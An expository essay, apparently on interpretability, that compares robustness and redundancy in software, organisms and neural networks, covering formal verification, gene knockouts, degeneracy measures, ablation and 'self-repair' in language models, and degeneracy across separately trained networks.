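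Schulte and colleagues suggest that software became robust through something like evolution, because the code still in use is the code that tolerated decades of programmers' edits and accidents. This may be partly true, but the sorting programs were only 29 to 38 lines long, and more than a quarter of their mutants survived. A simpler explanation is that people can write almost any computation in many ways, some of which differ by only one small change. Partial survival after damage is therefore weak evidence that a system evolved, even if trained networks sometimes survive differently, because other components change what they contribute.

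Random changes can even repair a program. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, then made 5,000 mutants of each that passed the original tests. In eight of the programs, at least one mutant fixed a planted bug. About 88 per cent of these fixes changed code more than five lines away from the bug, usually by preventing it from having any effect. An investigator who assumed that the bug was where the repair was made would usually have been wrong.

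### Programs that grow for decades

From the 1970s, the computer scientist Meir Lehman studied large commercial systems such as IBM's OS/360 and formulated eight "laws" about programs that people use and revise for years. According to the second law, such a program becomes more complex and harder to change unless people work to reduce the complexity. Programmers under pressure to add a feature usually patch it in without much regard for the original design. According to the seventh law, a program can age even if nobody changes its code. Its quality will seem to decline as the world changes, because its programmers' assumptions become less true.

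In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson tested the laws on 810 versions of the kernel, the core of Linux, released between 1994 and 2008. The data supported several of the laws, mainly those about growth and the stability of the development process. The result for complexity was less clear. They measured each function's complexity as roughly the number of decision points plus one, and the average fell over time, mainly because programmers had added many small functions.

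An average can fall this way without any old code becoming simpler. If ten functions each score 10 and programmers add ten more that each score 2, the average drops from 10 to 6. The second law is also hard to refute, since anyone who finds complexity falling can say that somebody must have worked to reduce it.

Even so, the exception in the law points to a difference between software and trained networks. Programmers can reorganise old code because they know roughly what its parts are for. Ordinary training has no equivalent step, though engineers can encourage simplicity, for example by penalising connections.

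Linux is now too large for anyone to read in full. The blog Shape of Code (2026) counted 259,939 functions in the kernel's source code in January 2026. Even someone reading the source can't always tell which function calls which, because a program can choose which function to call while it is running. This is a problem for tools that search code for mistakes.

### What designers leave behind

However, engineered software comes with clues that a trained network lacks. The Linux kernel keeps its memory management code in a directory called "mm", its file system code in "fs" and its networking code in "net", so an investigator knows where to start. Functions and variables have names, comments often explain why the code works as it does, and tests record what the programmers expected in particular cases. Any of these can be wrong or out of date, but even a misleading name gives an investigator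 a hypothesis to check. The labels in a network's file typically give only a layer number and a type of component, which don't help an investigator find out what a particular unit responds to.

Programmers don't write down everything they intend, though. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses bugs that break the implicit rules for how software should work. For example, a banking program might accept a transfer of minus £100 and so take money from the recipient. The program doesn't crash, so most automated tools won't detect the mistake. To recognise it, someone has to know what a transfer is for.

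### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification is the strongest method for checking software. It requires a specification, which is an exact mathematical statement of what the program should do, and a proof that the program meets the specification on every input. A computer checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the checker is a small program that has itself been verified, and that it rejects any invalid proof. It therefore matters little whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

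For example, suppose that a program should return the smallest of three numbers, a, b and c. A tester might confirm that it returns 1 when given 3, 1 and 2. But if the numbers are 32 bits long, there are about 79 billion billion billion possible inputs, and nobody can test them all. A proof needs only three cases:

- If a is no larger than b or c, the program returns a, which is correct.
- If that fails but b is no larger than a or c, the program returns b, which is also correct.
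- If both conditions fail, c must be the smallest, and the program returns c.

Writing the specification takes as much care as writing the proof. If the specification requires only that the result be no larger than a, b or c, a program that always returns the lowest number the computer can store will satisfy it. The specification must also require the result to be one of the three numbers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own specification and model of the program. They argue that now that AI has made proofs easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and what to assume.

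Proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved that its code does what a more abstract specification describes, assuming among other things that the processor works correctly. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each of the program's 8,700.

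*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are software that other programs reuse, and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Programmers were already testing these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into specifications, so nobody had to write out what each library was for.

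The guarantees are narrow but very strong. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to inputs under 64 MB and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, the tested routes into each library can't lead to a crash or a memory error. But an image library could meet this specification and still turn every photograph green. Claude also proved a more demanding property, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published specification. It could do this because engineers had already written down exactly what the format requires.

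Such a proof can establish what a program will do without helping anyone understand how it works. OpenNET reports that the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions is typically 600,000 lines long, and hardly anyone will read that. Thompson and Layzell likewise made their safety argument about the evolved chip without ever finding out how it measured time.

### Why most of a language model's behaviour has no specification

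The code that runs a language model is ordinary software, so engineers could in principle prove that it never crashes and does its arithmetic correctly. But that proof would hold for any weights, including random ones, so it would provide no evidence about whether the model's summaries are accurate.

To prove that a model always summarises accurately, someone would need an exact definition of an accurate summary for every possible document. The model's makers never needed one because they trained it using examples and a loss, which don't define what it should write about a new text. The loss may not even measure what people want, since a model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce common mistakes. Such definitions may also be hard to write. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that there is no short description of how to recognise everyday objects, a full specification of that task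 would be enormous.

AI companies publish plain-language descriptions of how their models should behave. But a proof checker can't use them, because whether words such as "honest" and "harmful" apply depends on facts outside the conversation. For example, whether it is harmful to explain how two chemicals react may depend on who is asking and what they plan to do.

Some tasks have exact specifications. The small Transformer that learned division modulo 97 has only 9,312 possible questions, so a researcher can check them all. Arithmetic in a large model is harder to check, because the same sum can appear in any number of texts. The model may also make mistakes, in which case no one can prove that it is always right. The claim that it is nearly always right might be true, but someone would first have to define which texts count as typical.

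Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by verifying what a model produces. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. The proof would be just as good however complicated the network that wrote it. But this works only where people can specify the result they want, as they can for a sorting program but not for most medical advice or a summary of a financial document.

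## What happens when parts are removed

Living things and trained networks often survive the loss of a part, and software often survives damage too. More than a third of the programs that Schulte and colleagues randomly altered still passed every test. Resilience is one reason networks can seem more like organs than software, but since software shares it, comparing how organisms and networks survive is more useful.

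### Missing genes and lost organs

A person can donate one kidney and live a normal life with the other. Two kidneys are about as close to pure redundancy as the human body gets, and most biological backups are less alike. In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally reviewed examples from many levels of biology and argued that degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job, is everywhere. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, builds on their argument and gives the example of glucose, which cells can break down through two chemical pathways that can stand in for each other but differ in their overall effects on the cell.

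Edelman and Gally also thought that degeneracy separates evolved systems from designed ones. Engineers usually give each component one job and add identical spares, which makes cause and effect easier to follow. This seems right as a description of good engineering practice, but it is too strong a claim about large software, since Debian's users can choose between several quite different web browsers.

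Biologists study robustness with gene knockouts, in which they delete or disable a gene and see what changes. They have deleted nearly all of the roughly 6,000 genes in baker's yeast, one at a time. The yeast can still grow on rich laboratory food after about four in five of these deletions, though many of the deleted genes matter when the food or temperature changes.

According to Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, biologists believe that more than half of genes' robustness to mutation comes from many different parts acting together, rather than from the more obvious source, a second copy of the gene. They suggest one way this could work, which resembles a restaurant covering for a sick cashier. A waiter who can work the till takes over, and a cook who can wait on tables fills in for the waiter. The cook has in effect covered for the cashier without being able to work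 the till. An investigator who watched only the till would see no change and might miss the cook's role.

Whitacre and Bender tested the idea in a simulation of proteins that could each do two jobs. In one version, some proteins were exact duplicates, while in the other, the proteins' abilities only partly overlapped. Both versions had the same abilities in total, but the one with partial overlap coped better with changes in its environment, and its advantage grew with the size of the system. The result makes the mechanism plausible, though a simulation can't show how much real cells rely on it.

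Organisms can also change their remaining parts. After a kidney donation, the other kidney grows and filters more blood, so the donor ends up with well over half of the original capacity. Cells adjust similarly by changing gene expression, or how actively they use a gene to make its product. Statins, for example, block an enzyme that liver cells need to make cholesterol. The cells respond by making more of that enzyme and more of the receptors that take cholesterol out of the blood, and these extra receptors are largely why the drugs work.

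Whitacre describes a family of yeast genes for adhesins, proteins that help cells stick to things. The genes normally have separate roles, but they can do each other's jobs when their expression levels change. This shows that yeast has potential substitutes, but not that a cell starts using them when it loses a gene.

Compensation like this makes knockouts hard to interpret. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity*, which concerns a brain area important for memory, warns against misreading knockout animals because organisms compensate all the time. A mouse that has lacked a gene since conception has had its whole development to adjust. Ay and Krakauer therefore distinguish how much a part contributes while it is present from how much the system changes once the part is gone. A knockout measures only the change, which can be small even if the part contributed a lot.

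### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

In 1999, Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed exact measures of redundancy and degeneracy. These use entropy, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between some parts A and the system's output O is

MI(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O)

where H(A, O) is the entropy of the two taken together. It is the number of bits that someone learns about the output by knowing the state of the parts. Because mutual information can't distinguish cause from effect, the investigator injects random noise into the parts and measures how much of it reaches the output. The symbol MIᴾ, with P for perturbation, stands for the result.

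Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, give the formula for redundancy as

R(X; O) = Σⱼ MIᴾ(Xⱼ; O) − MIᴾ(X; O)

where X is the whole system and Xⱼ is one of its parts. The formula adds up the influence of each part on its own and subtracts the influence of the whole system. If the parts duplicate each other, the sum is larger than the whole.

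The formula for degeneracy, which Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, use, also considers groups of parts:

D(X; O) = Σₖ [average MIᴾ(Xᵏ; O) − (k/n) × MIᴾ(X; O)]

Here n is the number of parts, Xᵏ is a group of k parts, the average is over all groups of that size, and the sum runs from k = 1 to k = n. If each part had a separate share of the influence, a group of k parts would have k/n of the total. Degeneracy measures how far groups exceed that share.

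Suppose someone flips three switches, A, B and C, at random. They could control lamps in three ways:

- **Separate lamps.** Each switch controls its own lamp.
- **A staircase light.** There is one lamp, and flipping any switch turns it on or off.
- **Shared lamps.** A changes lamps 1 and 2, B changes lamps 2 and 3, and C changes lamps 1 and 3. Flipping A and B together has the same effect as flipping C, because lamp 2 changes twice and ends up as it was.

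| | Separate lamps | Staircase light | Shared lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of one switch (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Influence of two switches | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Influence of all three | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Redundancy, R | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Degeneracy, D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the shared lamps, redundancy is (1 + 1 + 1) − 2 = 1. A single switch has 1 bit of influence, compared with a proportional share of 2/3, and a pair has 2 bits, compared with 4/3, so degeneracy is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. The staircase light has the same degeneracy but twice the redundancy, because any one of its switches can replace any other. With the shared lamps, replacing C takes both A and B. The degeneracy score alone doesn't distinguish identical spares from different parts that can cover for each other, so it helps to calculate both measures.

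The shared lamps also illustrate a practical test. Someone can lose one switch and still produce all four lamp patterns, but losing a second leaves only two patterns. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference (2020)* uses degeneracy to explain a similar effect in brains, where several lesions together can do more harm than the sum of what each does alone.

These measures are impractical for large systems. Kocaoglu and Alexander point out that 100 parts that can each be on or off have about 10³⁰ possible states, far too many to sample. Even GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Albert and colleagues also object that the redundancy measure gives a single number without identifying the redundant parts.

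Albert and colleagues propose counting spare connections instead. If gene A switches on gene C both directly and through gene B, the direct connection is spare. Their measure is the share of connections that can be removed while still leaving a route wherever there was one, which they can compute for networks with thousands of parts. But it describes only the wiring, and the route through B might be too weak or slow to replace the direct one.

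Kocaoglu and Alexander also found a flaw in the measure of degeneracy when they simulated networks of ten genes. Cutting connections raised the networks' measured degeneracy when it should have lowered it. The genes that had been cut off never changed state, and the measure did not distinguish this from robustness. When every gene was allowed to switch occasionally at random, degeneracy fell with damage as expected. Similarly, an output that stays the same after an intervention may be well protected, or it may have no connection to the part that was altered.

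### How researchers ablate part of a language model

A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers for each position in the text. Each attention head and each layer of units adds its output to these numbers, and later components take the result as input. An ablation replaces one component's output while the model processes a text.

Researchers usually choose the replacement in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the component's contribution to zero. Mean ablation uses its average contribution over many texts. Resample ablation uses its contribution on another, randomly chosen text.

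The choice of replacement value matters because zero may be very unusual for a unit. Suppose a unit's output is always between 5 and 7. Training adjusted later components to values near 6, so a zero may disrupt them even if the unit carries no useful information. Replacing the output with its average avoids this problem. Resampling, which uses the unit's output on a different text, keeps the values realistic but brings in information from that text.

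### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers soon found that ablations in language models can do surprisingly little damage. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave the bag to" with "Anna". Three attention heads, called name movers, provide much of the increase in the model's score for "Anna". When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, others that they called backup name movers made up for much of the loss.

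*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect using the margin between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. The margin is normally 2.57, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the right name. Without the three name movers, it falls to 2.29, or about 10 to 1. Ablating the name movers and the eight known backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

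In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, compensated for each other. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Researchers now usually call it self-repair, meaning that behaviour partly survives an ablation because other components' contributions change.

The most systematic study before this year's work was by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda in 2024. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that they found two partial causes of self-repair. One is normalisation, a step that rescales the model's internal state to a standard size. For example, two contributions of sizes 6 and 8, at right angles to each other, add up to a state of size 10. If a researcher removes the 6, normalisation scales the 8 up to 10, so everything that depends on it gets 25% more input.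 The other is a small number of units that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that self-repair comes from fixed relationships between components that exist before any ablation. A single deletion can't test this because it compares only two conditions. A component that switches on only after damage might give the same two readings as one that always responds in proportion to its input. So they varied the strength of the intervention.

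Researchers asked four models of seven to nine billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model, one or two units, which the researchers called the core, carried slightly more than half of the signal behind the verdict.

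When a researcher forces a core unit to take some value v, the dose is

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is halfway between the unit's normal values for the two statements. Δ is its value for the other statement in the pair minus its value for the one that the model is judging.

Suppose the unit's value is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, and the model is judging the true one. Then m is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the unit at 6 gives a dose of +1, the full normal signal. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, so the unit no longer carries information about which statement the model is reading. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of −1, the signal for the false statement.

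The usual ablations fall at different points on this scale. Zero ablation gives our unit a dose of −2, which sends an exaggerated version of the opposite signal rather than just removing the original. If the unit's average over many statements is 5, mean ablation gives a dose of +0.5, which leaves half the signal in place. Resampling gives roughly +1 if the substitute value comes from another true statement and roughly −1 if it comes from a false one. Doses can be very large for pairs that the unit barely distinguishes, because Δ is then close to zero. Mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in these experiments. Researchers who thought they were simply removing a component were therefore giving each text a different dose.

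Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contribution of components in later layers. At each dose, they replaced a component's activity with the activity it would have for the other statement, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. They found that the contribution of a later component r roughly follows

Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

- Eᵣ(λ) is the component's contribution at dose λ. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.
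- ownᵣ is the contribution that remains at a dose of 0, when the core carries no signal. It can differ between true and false statements, because a component may get information by other routes.
- γᵣ is the amount by which the contribution changes for each unit of dose. It is the same for true and false statements.

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal more strongly as that signal grows. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

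One counterweight in the Gemma model has a γ of about −0.73 and, for true statements, an own value of about −0.33. Its normal contribution is therefore −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, which opposes the right verdict. At a dose of 0 the contribution shrinks to −0.33, and at −1 it becomes +0.40. A researcher who ablated the core would see this unit oppose the verdict less, or even support it, and might conclude that the unit had begun to compensate. But only the unit's input changed, while its response to the core stayed the same.

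Similarly, a car that loses part of its engine power slows down less than one might expect, because air resistance falls as the car slows. The fault hasn't changed how air resistance depends on speed.

Across the four models, 68 of the 81 later components had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The mix probably isn't typical, since Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "wrong". Of the other 13, seven had almost no slope and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

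To check the shape of the response, they fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contribution at +½ and −½. The typical error was about 9% of the component's range. Slightly curved lines predicted these points better, so the results support a smooth, roughly proportional response more than an exactly linear one. Still, a component that switched on only when the core failed should have looked quite different.

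The weights also partly predict what a removal will do. Ahmad and colleagues compared the pattern that the core adds to the internal state with the pattern that each later component responds to. The better the two matched, the larger γ tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This comparison can't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, but it suggests that the relationship is a property of the network rather than a product of the experiment.

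They also tested the original name-mover circuit in GPT-2 Small, whose components other researchers had identified. Ten of its heads are in later layers than the core, so changing the core could affect them. Seven followed the law, including five of the supposed backups, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whichever word the model is about to predict. Two of the remaining three barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled the suppressing head along with the core.

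This is good evidence that counterweights cause much of the apparent self-repair in these cases, but the main experiments involve only one task and one word of output. Responses also level off outside the range from −1 to +1, and many ordinary ablations fall outside it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components might have almost no connection to the core in normal operation and become active only after an ablation, and their results don't rule this out. They only conjecture that counterweights also explain why models partly recover after researchers remove a tendency to refuse requests or try to make them forget something.

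Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but it could still be a cause elsewhere. They had mostly swapped the core's signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the internal state as a deletion can.

### Finding components that matter only after a loss

A full account of a behaviour must identify the components that can sustain it after others are removed, even if no new component becomes active. Ablating components one at a time in a working model may not reveal them. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can be impossible to tell apart with any method that measures each component separately in the intact model.

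Their method, published in July 2026, therefore tests each candidate twice. The researcher supplies a set of main components, S, and calculates for each candidate u

score = effect of ablating u when S is missing − effect of ablating u when S is present

where an effect is the size of the change in the model's predictions. If ablating a head has an effect of 0.1 normally and 0.9 after the name movers are gone, its score is 0.8. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

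When the three name movers were removed, the method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%, and chance is 50%. The choice of heads mattered, because when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% figure fell to about 40%.

They then checked whether the heads they had found sustained the behaviour. They removed the name movers again, but held the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs so that these could not respond. The margin in favour of the right name fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. Adding the eight top-scoring heads to their circuit description also roughly halved the gap between the circuit's and the full model's responses to losing the name movers.

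The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. In 12 further tests, mostly with different sets of main components, the score agreed with a separate measure of compensation 11 times, but the average correlation was only about 0.12. In eight other models, the heads that the method chose completed a circuit for repeating earlier text better than random heads did, but they beat the next most obvious heads, a harder comparison, in only five of the eight. The method also requires someone to identify the main components first.

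The measurements by Gong and colleagues fit the idea of a standing counterweight fairly well, although their description of the backups as dormant heads that wake up seems to conflict with it. The known backups already added 0.57 to the margin before anyone removed the name movers, and 1.68 afterwards. The backups' response also grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers. A head can help with the right answer and still be a counterweight, as long as it helps more when the core's signal is weaker.

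### What it means when a removal changes nothing

In all these experiments, the language model's weights stay the same. A researcher changes some numbers while the model is processing a text, and later components apply the same rules to different inputs. When the model runs again without the intervention, it behaves exactly as before. "Self-repair" is therefore a misleading name, because the model doesn't repair anything.

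An organism that loses a part may keep changing after the damage. When one kidney is lost, the other grows. Liver cells alter their gene expression, and a zebra finch with a damaged brain region can recover its song. The closest equivalent for a network would be further training after the ablation, which lets the remaining weights adjust. Networks resemble organisms in how often they survive a loss, but an ablation experiment gives no evidence that they can adapt to it as organisms do.

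A researcher who removes part of a network or an organism and sees no change can't conclude that the part does nothing. The test may not have depended on the part, as with many of the transistors that Jonas and Kording disabled. Other parts may have covered for it, or a part that normally counteracts it may have become less active and hidden the loss. In a network, the ablation may also have changed very little because the resampled value happened to carry the same signal as the original. An organism may also have reorganised itself since the injury.

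A removal that does great damage also doesn't prove that the part was essential, since a zero ablation may have sent a strong false signal instead of removing a true one.

These problems are easier to deal with in a network than in an animal. A researcher can choose how strongly to disrupt a part and hold every later component at its normal output, which isolates the part's direct effect on the answer. The researcher can then release the later components one at a time to see which ones compensate for the loss. Nobody can keep the rest of a mouse's body from responding to the removal of a gene, although suddenly silencing a brain region leaves the animal little time to adapt.

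Testing the removal of groups of parts is harder because the number of possible groups grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and much larger models have thousands of heads and millions of units. Researchers can test only a small fraction of these combinations. When they report that a component is unnecessary, the claim applies only to the inputs, type of ablation and combinations they tried. Under untested conditions, another component may still depend on it or replace it.

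## Comparing many systems that do the same job

An explanation of how one system does a job may only partly apply to another system that does the same job. Researchers can test how much of it applies by collecting many animals, or many networks from separate training runs, that behave alike and checking whether their insides match. Such comparisons measure degeneracy between whole systems. They matter for inspectability because people have to inspect each system separately if the insides differ.

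### The rhythm of a crab's stomach

Crabs and lobsters have a small group of neurons, the pyloric circuit, that drives the muscles between the stomach and the hindgut. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (Stolting and Beer, 2026) describes the circuit's rhythm. One anterior burster neuron and two pyloric dilator neurons form a pacemaker that fires in regular bursts, and each burst inhibits the circuit's other neurons. After the burst ends, the single lateral pyloric neuron fires. A group of pyloric neurons starts firing just before the lateral pyloric neuron stops, and then the pacemaker fires again. The muscles work properly only if the neurons fire in this order.

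A neuron's firing depends on its ion channels, which let electric current through its membrane. Each type of channel and each synapse between neurons has a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. These conductances are roughly the circuit's equivalent of weights.

In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder investigated how far the rhythm determines these numbers. They simulated every combination of several versions of each type of neuron and various synapse strengths, more than 20 million circuits in all. About 450,000 of them, or 2 per cent, produced a rhythm that matched recordings from real animals. Bernard (2023) reprints the activity of two of the simulated circuits in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*. Their rhythms look almost the same, although their channels and synapses differ greatly.

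Real animals vary too. According to Marder's 2018 conference talk, *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, many of the parameters that matter for the rhythm differ two- to six-fold between animals. Marder infers that each animal, at any moment in its life, has found its own "good enough" solution.

This variation makes sense if neurons regulate their activity rather than their conductances. When researchers cut off the circuit's input from the rest of the nervous system, the rhythm stops and then returns over several days, often with different conductances than before. Each neuron apparently uses the calcium that flows into it to track its average activity, and adjusts its ion channels if that average is too high or too low. It is less obvious why the firing order returns, since neurons can fire in the wrong order and still have the same averages.

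Stolting and Beer studied this problem in simulated three-neuron circuits, searching for the best regulation rule for each one. For some circuits they found a rule that reliably restored the order after a disturbance, but for others they found none. A rule succeeded if every setting it could reach that had the target averages also had the right order. Similarly, the loss used in training measures only a network's outputs, so it doesn't determine which of many internal arrangements will produce them.

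Animals with different conductances may behave alike only in ordinary conditions. Marder says that crabs' rhythms withstand large disturbances remarkably well, but that extreme ones make the circuits "crash", which reveals the hidden differences. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) add in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* that circuits from different animals crash in different ways at extreme temperatures.

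They also simulated simpler circuits in which two neurons inhibit each other and take turns firing. Their 750 model neurons formed 281,625 pairs, and about half of these could produce a proper rhythm with suitable synapses. They then strengthened or weakened the channels of 7,690 working circuits in small steps. Circuits with nearly the same rhythm could respond very differently, but certain combinations of conductances predicted the responses even without information about the rest of the circuit.

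Bernard explains how this can make averages misleading in experiments. If researchers block one kind of potassium channel in several animals, the rhythm may weaken in an animal that relies on the channel and stay the same in one that doesn't. The average effect may then not match the effect in any actual animal, much as the average of 2 and −2, the two square roots of 4, is 0, which isn't a square root of 4.

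Someone who has studied one crab can therefore expect the next one to have the same types of neuron firing in the same order, but not the same conductances or response to a drug or extreme heat. Some broader patterns may hold despite the variation. For example, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports on many model circuits, which tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their neurons' own channels.

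### Training the same network many times

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison of 3,400 recurrent networks. Each unit in such a network takes input from the other units' values a moment earlier, which gives the network a memory. The networks learned one of four tasks:

- remembering the latest signal on each of several channels
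- deciding which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was stronger
- producing a wave of a requested frequency
- tracking a position from information about direction and speed

The researchers trained networks in groups of 50, starting each network from different random weights and stopping at about the same low loss. Huang and Rajan (2026), in a summary with the same title, compare the networks to students who all solve a maths problem correctly using completely different approaches.

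Huang and colleagues measured the differences at three levels. For behaviour, they made the delays or trials twice as long as in training and recorded how much the networks' errors varied. For dynamics, they compared the rules by which each network's activity changes from one moment to the next. For weights, they calculated

distance = smallest value of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖ over all reorderings P

where W₁ and W₂ are the two networks' tables of weights, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. The reordering is necessary because the numbering of units is arbitrary. If unit 1 strongly excites unit 2 in one network, and unit 2 strongly excites unit 1 in another, the tables look different, but renumbering the units can make them identical.

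They then changed one condition at a time:

| Condition that increased | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Feature learning | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Size of the network | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Penalties that favour few or simple connections | Fell | Fell | Fell |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal patterns rather than relying on the random ones it started with. Harder tasks require more of it. They also leave fewer workable solutions, which probably explains why the networks' dynamics became more alike. But the networks' weights moved further from their random starting points and ended up further apart. Comparing weights would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing dynamics about whether harder tasks make networks more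 alike.

Huang and colleagues obtained the result for size while holding feature learning constant, because larger networks ordinarily rely more on their initial random patterns, which can make their dynamics less alike. With that caveat, understanding the dynamics of one large network would give an investigator a good start on another that had learned the same hard task. A map of what individual weights do would help much less.

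Like crabs, networks that do the same job may behave differently only in unfamiliar conditions. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, a network receives two pulses and must then wait as long as the gap between them before producing a third. Some networks timed the two intervals with separate sequences of internal states, while others used the same sequence for both. Both methods worked for the gaps used in training. But when the second pulse came unusually late, a network that reused its sequence could produce the third pulse before the second arrived.

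The 400 networks for each task nevertheless fell into a handful of types. Turner and colleagues could partly predict a network's type from its activity on ordinary inputs. An investigator could therefore study one network of each type thoroughly and then try to identify the type of any new one, which is far less work than studying every network from scratch.

For some tasks, ordinary training seems to produce only one type of solution, even though others exist. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks from different random starting weights to add up one of two streams of numbers while ignoring the other. All 40 found essentially the same solution, in which the network's activity moves along a line as the total changes. The researchers got a different solution, which tracked the total with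 oscillations, only when they penalised new networks for activity that resembled the first solution's. Across the study's three tasks, such alternatives sometimes did better than the standard solution under difficult conditions.

So separate training runs may agree or disagree, depending on the task and on how the networks are tested. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, found both within one task. They trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms, from 4–7 to 30–50 cycles a second. Training scored only the frequency of the units' average output. The networks switched rhythm in three ways:

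- A different group of units became active.
- The units' average level of activity shifted, which changed how fast they oscillated.
- The units kept oscillating but changed their timing relative to each other, so that some frequencies cancelled out in the average.

The method for switching between a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run. But in every run, the slowest rhythm had a distinctive group of units, and a few fast-reacting units dominated the fastest rhythms. Someone who had studied one of these networks would know which three methods to look for in another, but not which pairs of rhythms each method would switch between.

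*Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) suggests why training runs so often agree. Its networks had to remember a number and reproduce it after a delay. When large weights were penalised, the best networks held the number steadily in one pattern of activity. The best networks under a penalty on activity instead passed a faint signal through a long chain of patterns and amplified it just in time for the answer, but this made them more sensitive to noise. Gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, so ordinary training favours the steady pattern. Activity also uses energy in a brain, so agreement among trained networks is weak evidence that a brain does the job the same way.

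### Many explanations of one network

Even a single network can have many apparently correct explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, a function that is on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network had two middle layers of three units each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still gave the right answers. They found 85 that did.

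They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might carry them out. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The researchers tested each candidate location by changing the supposed intermediate values and checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

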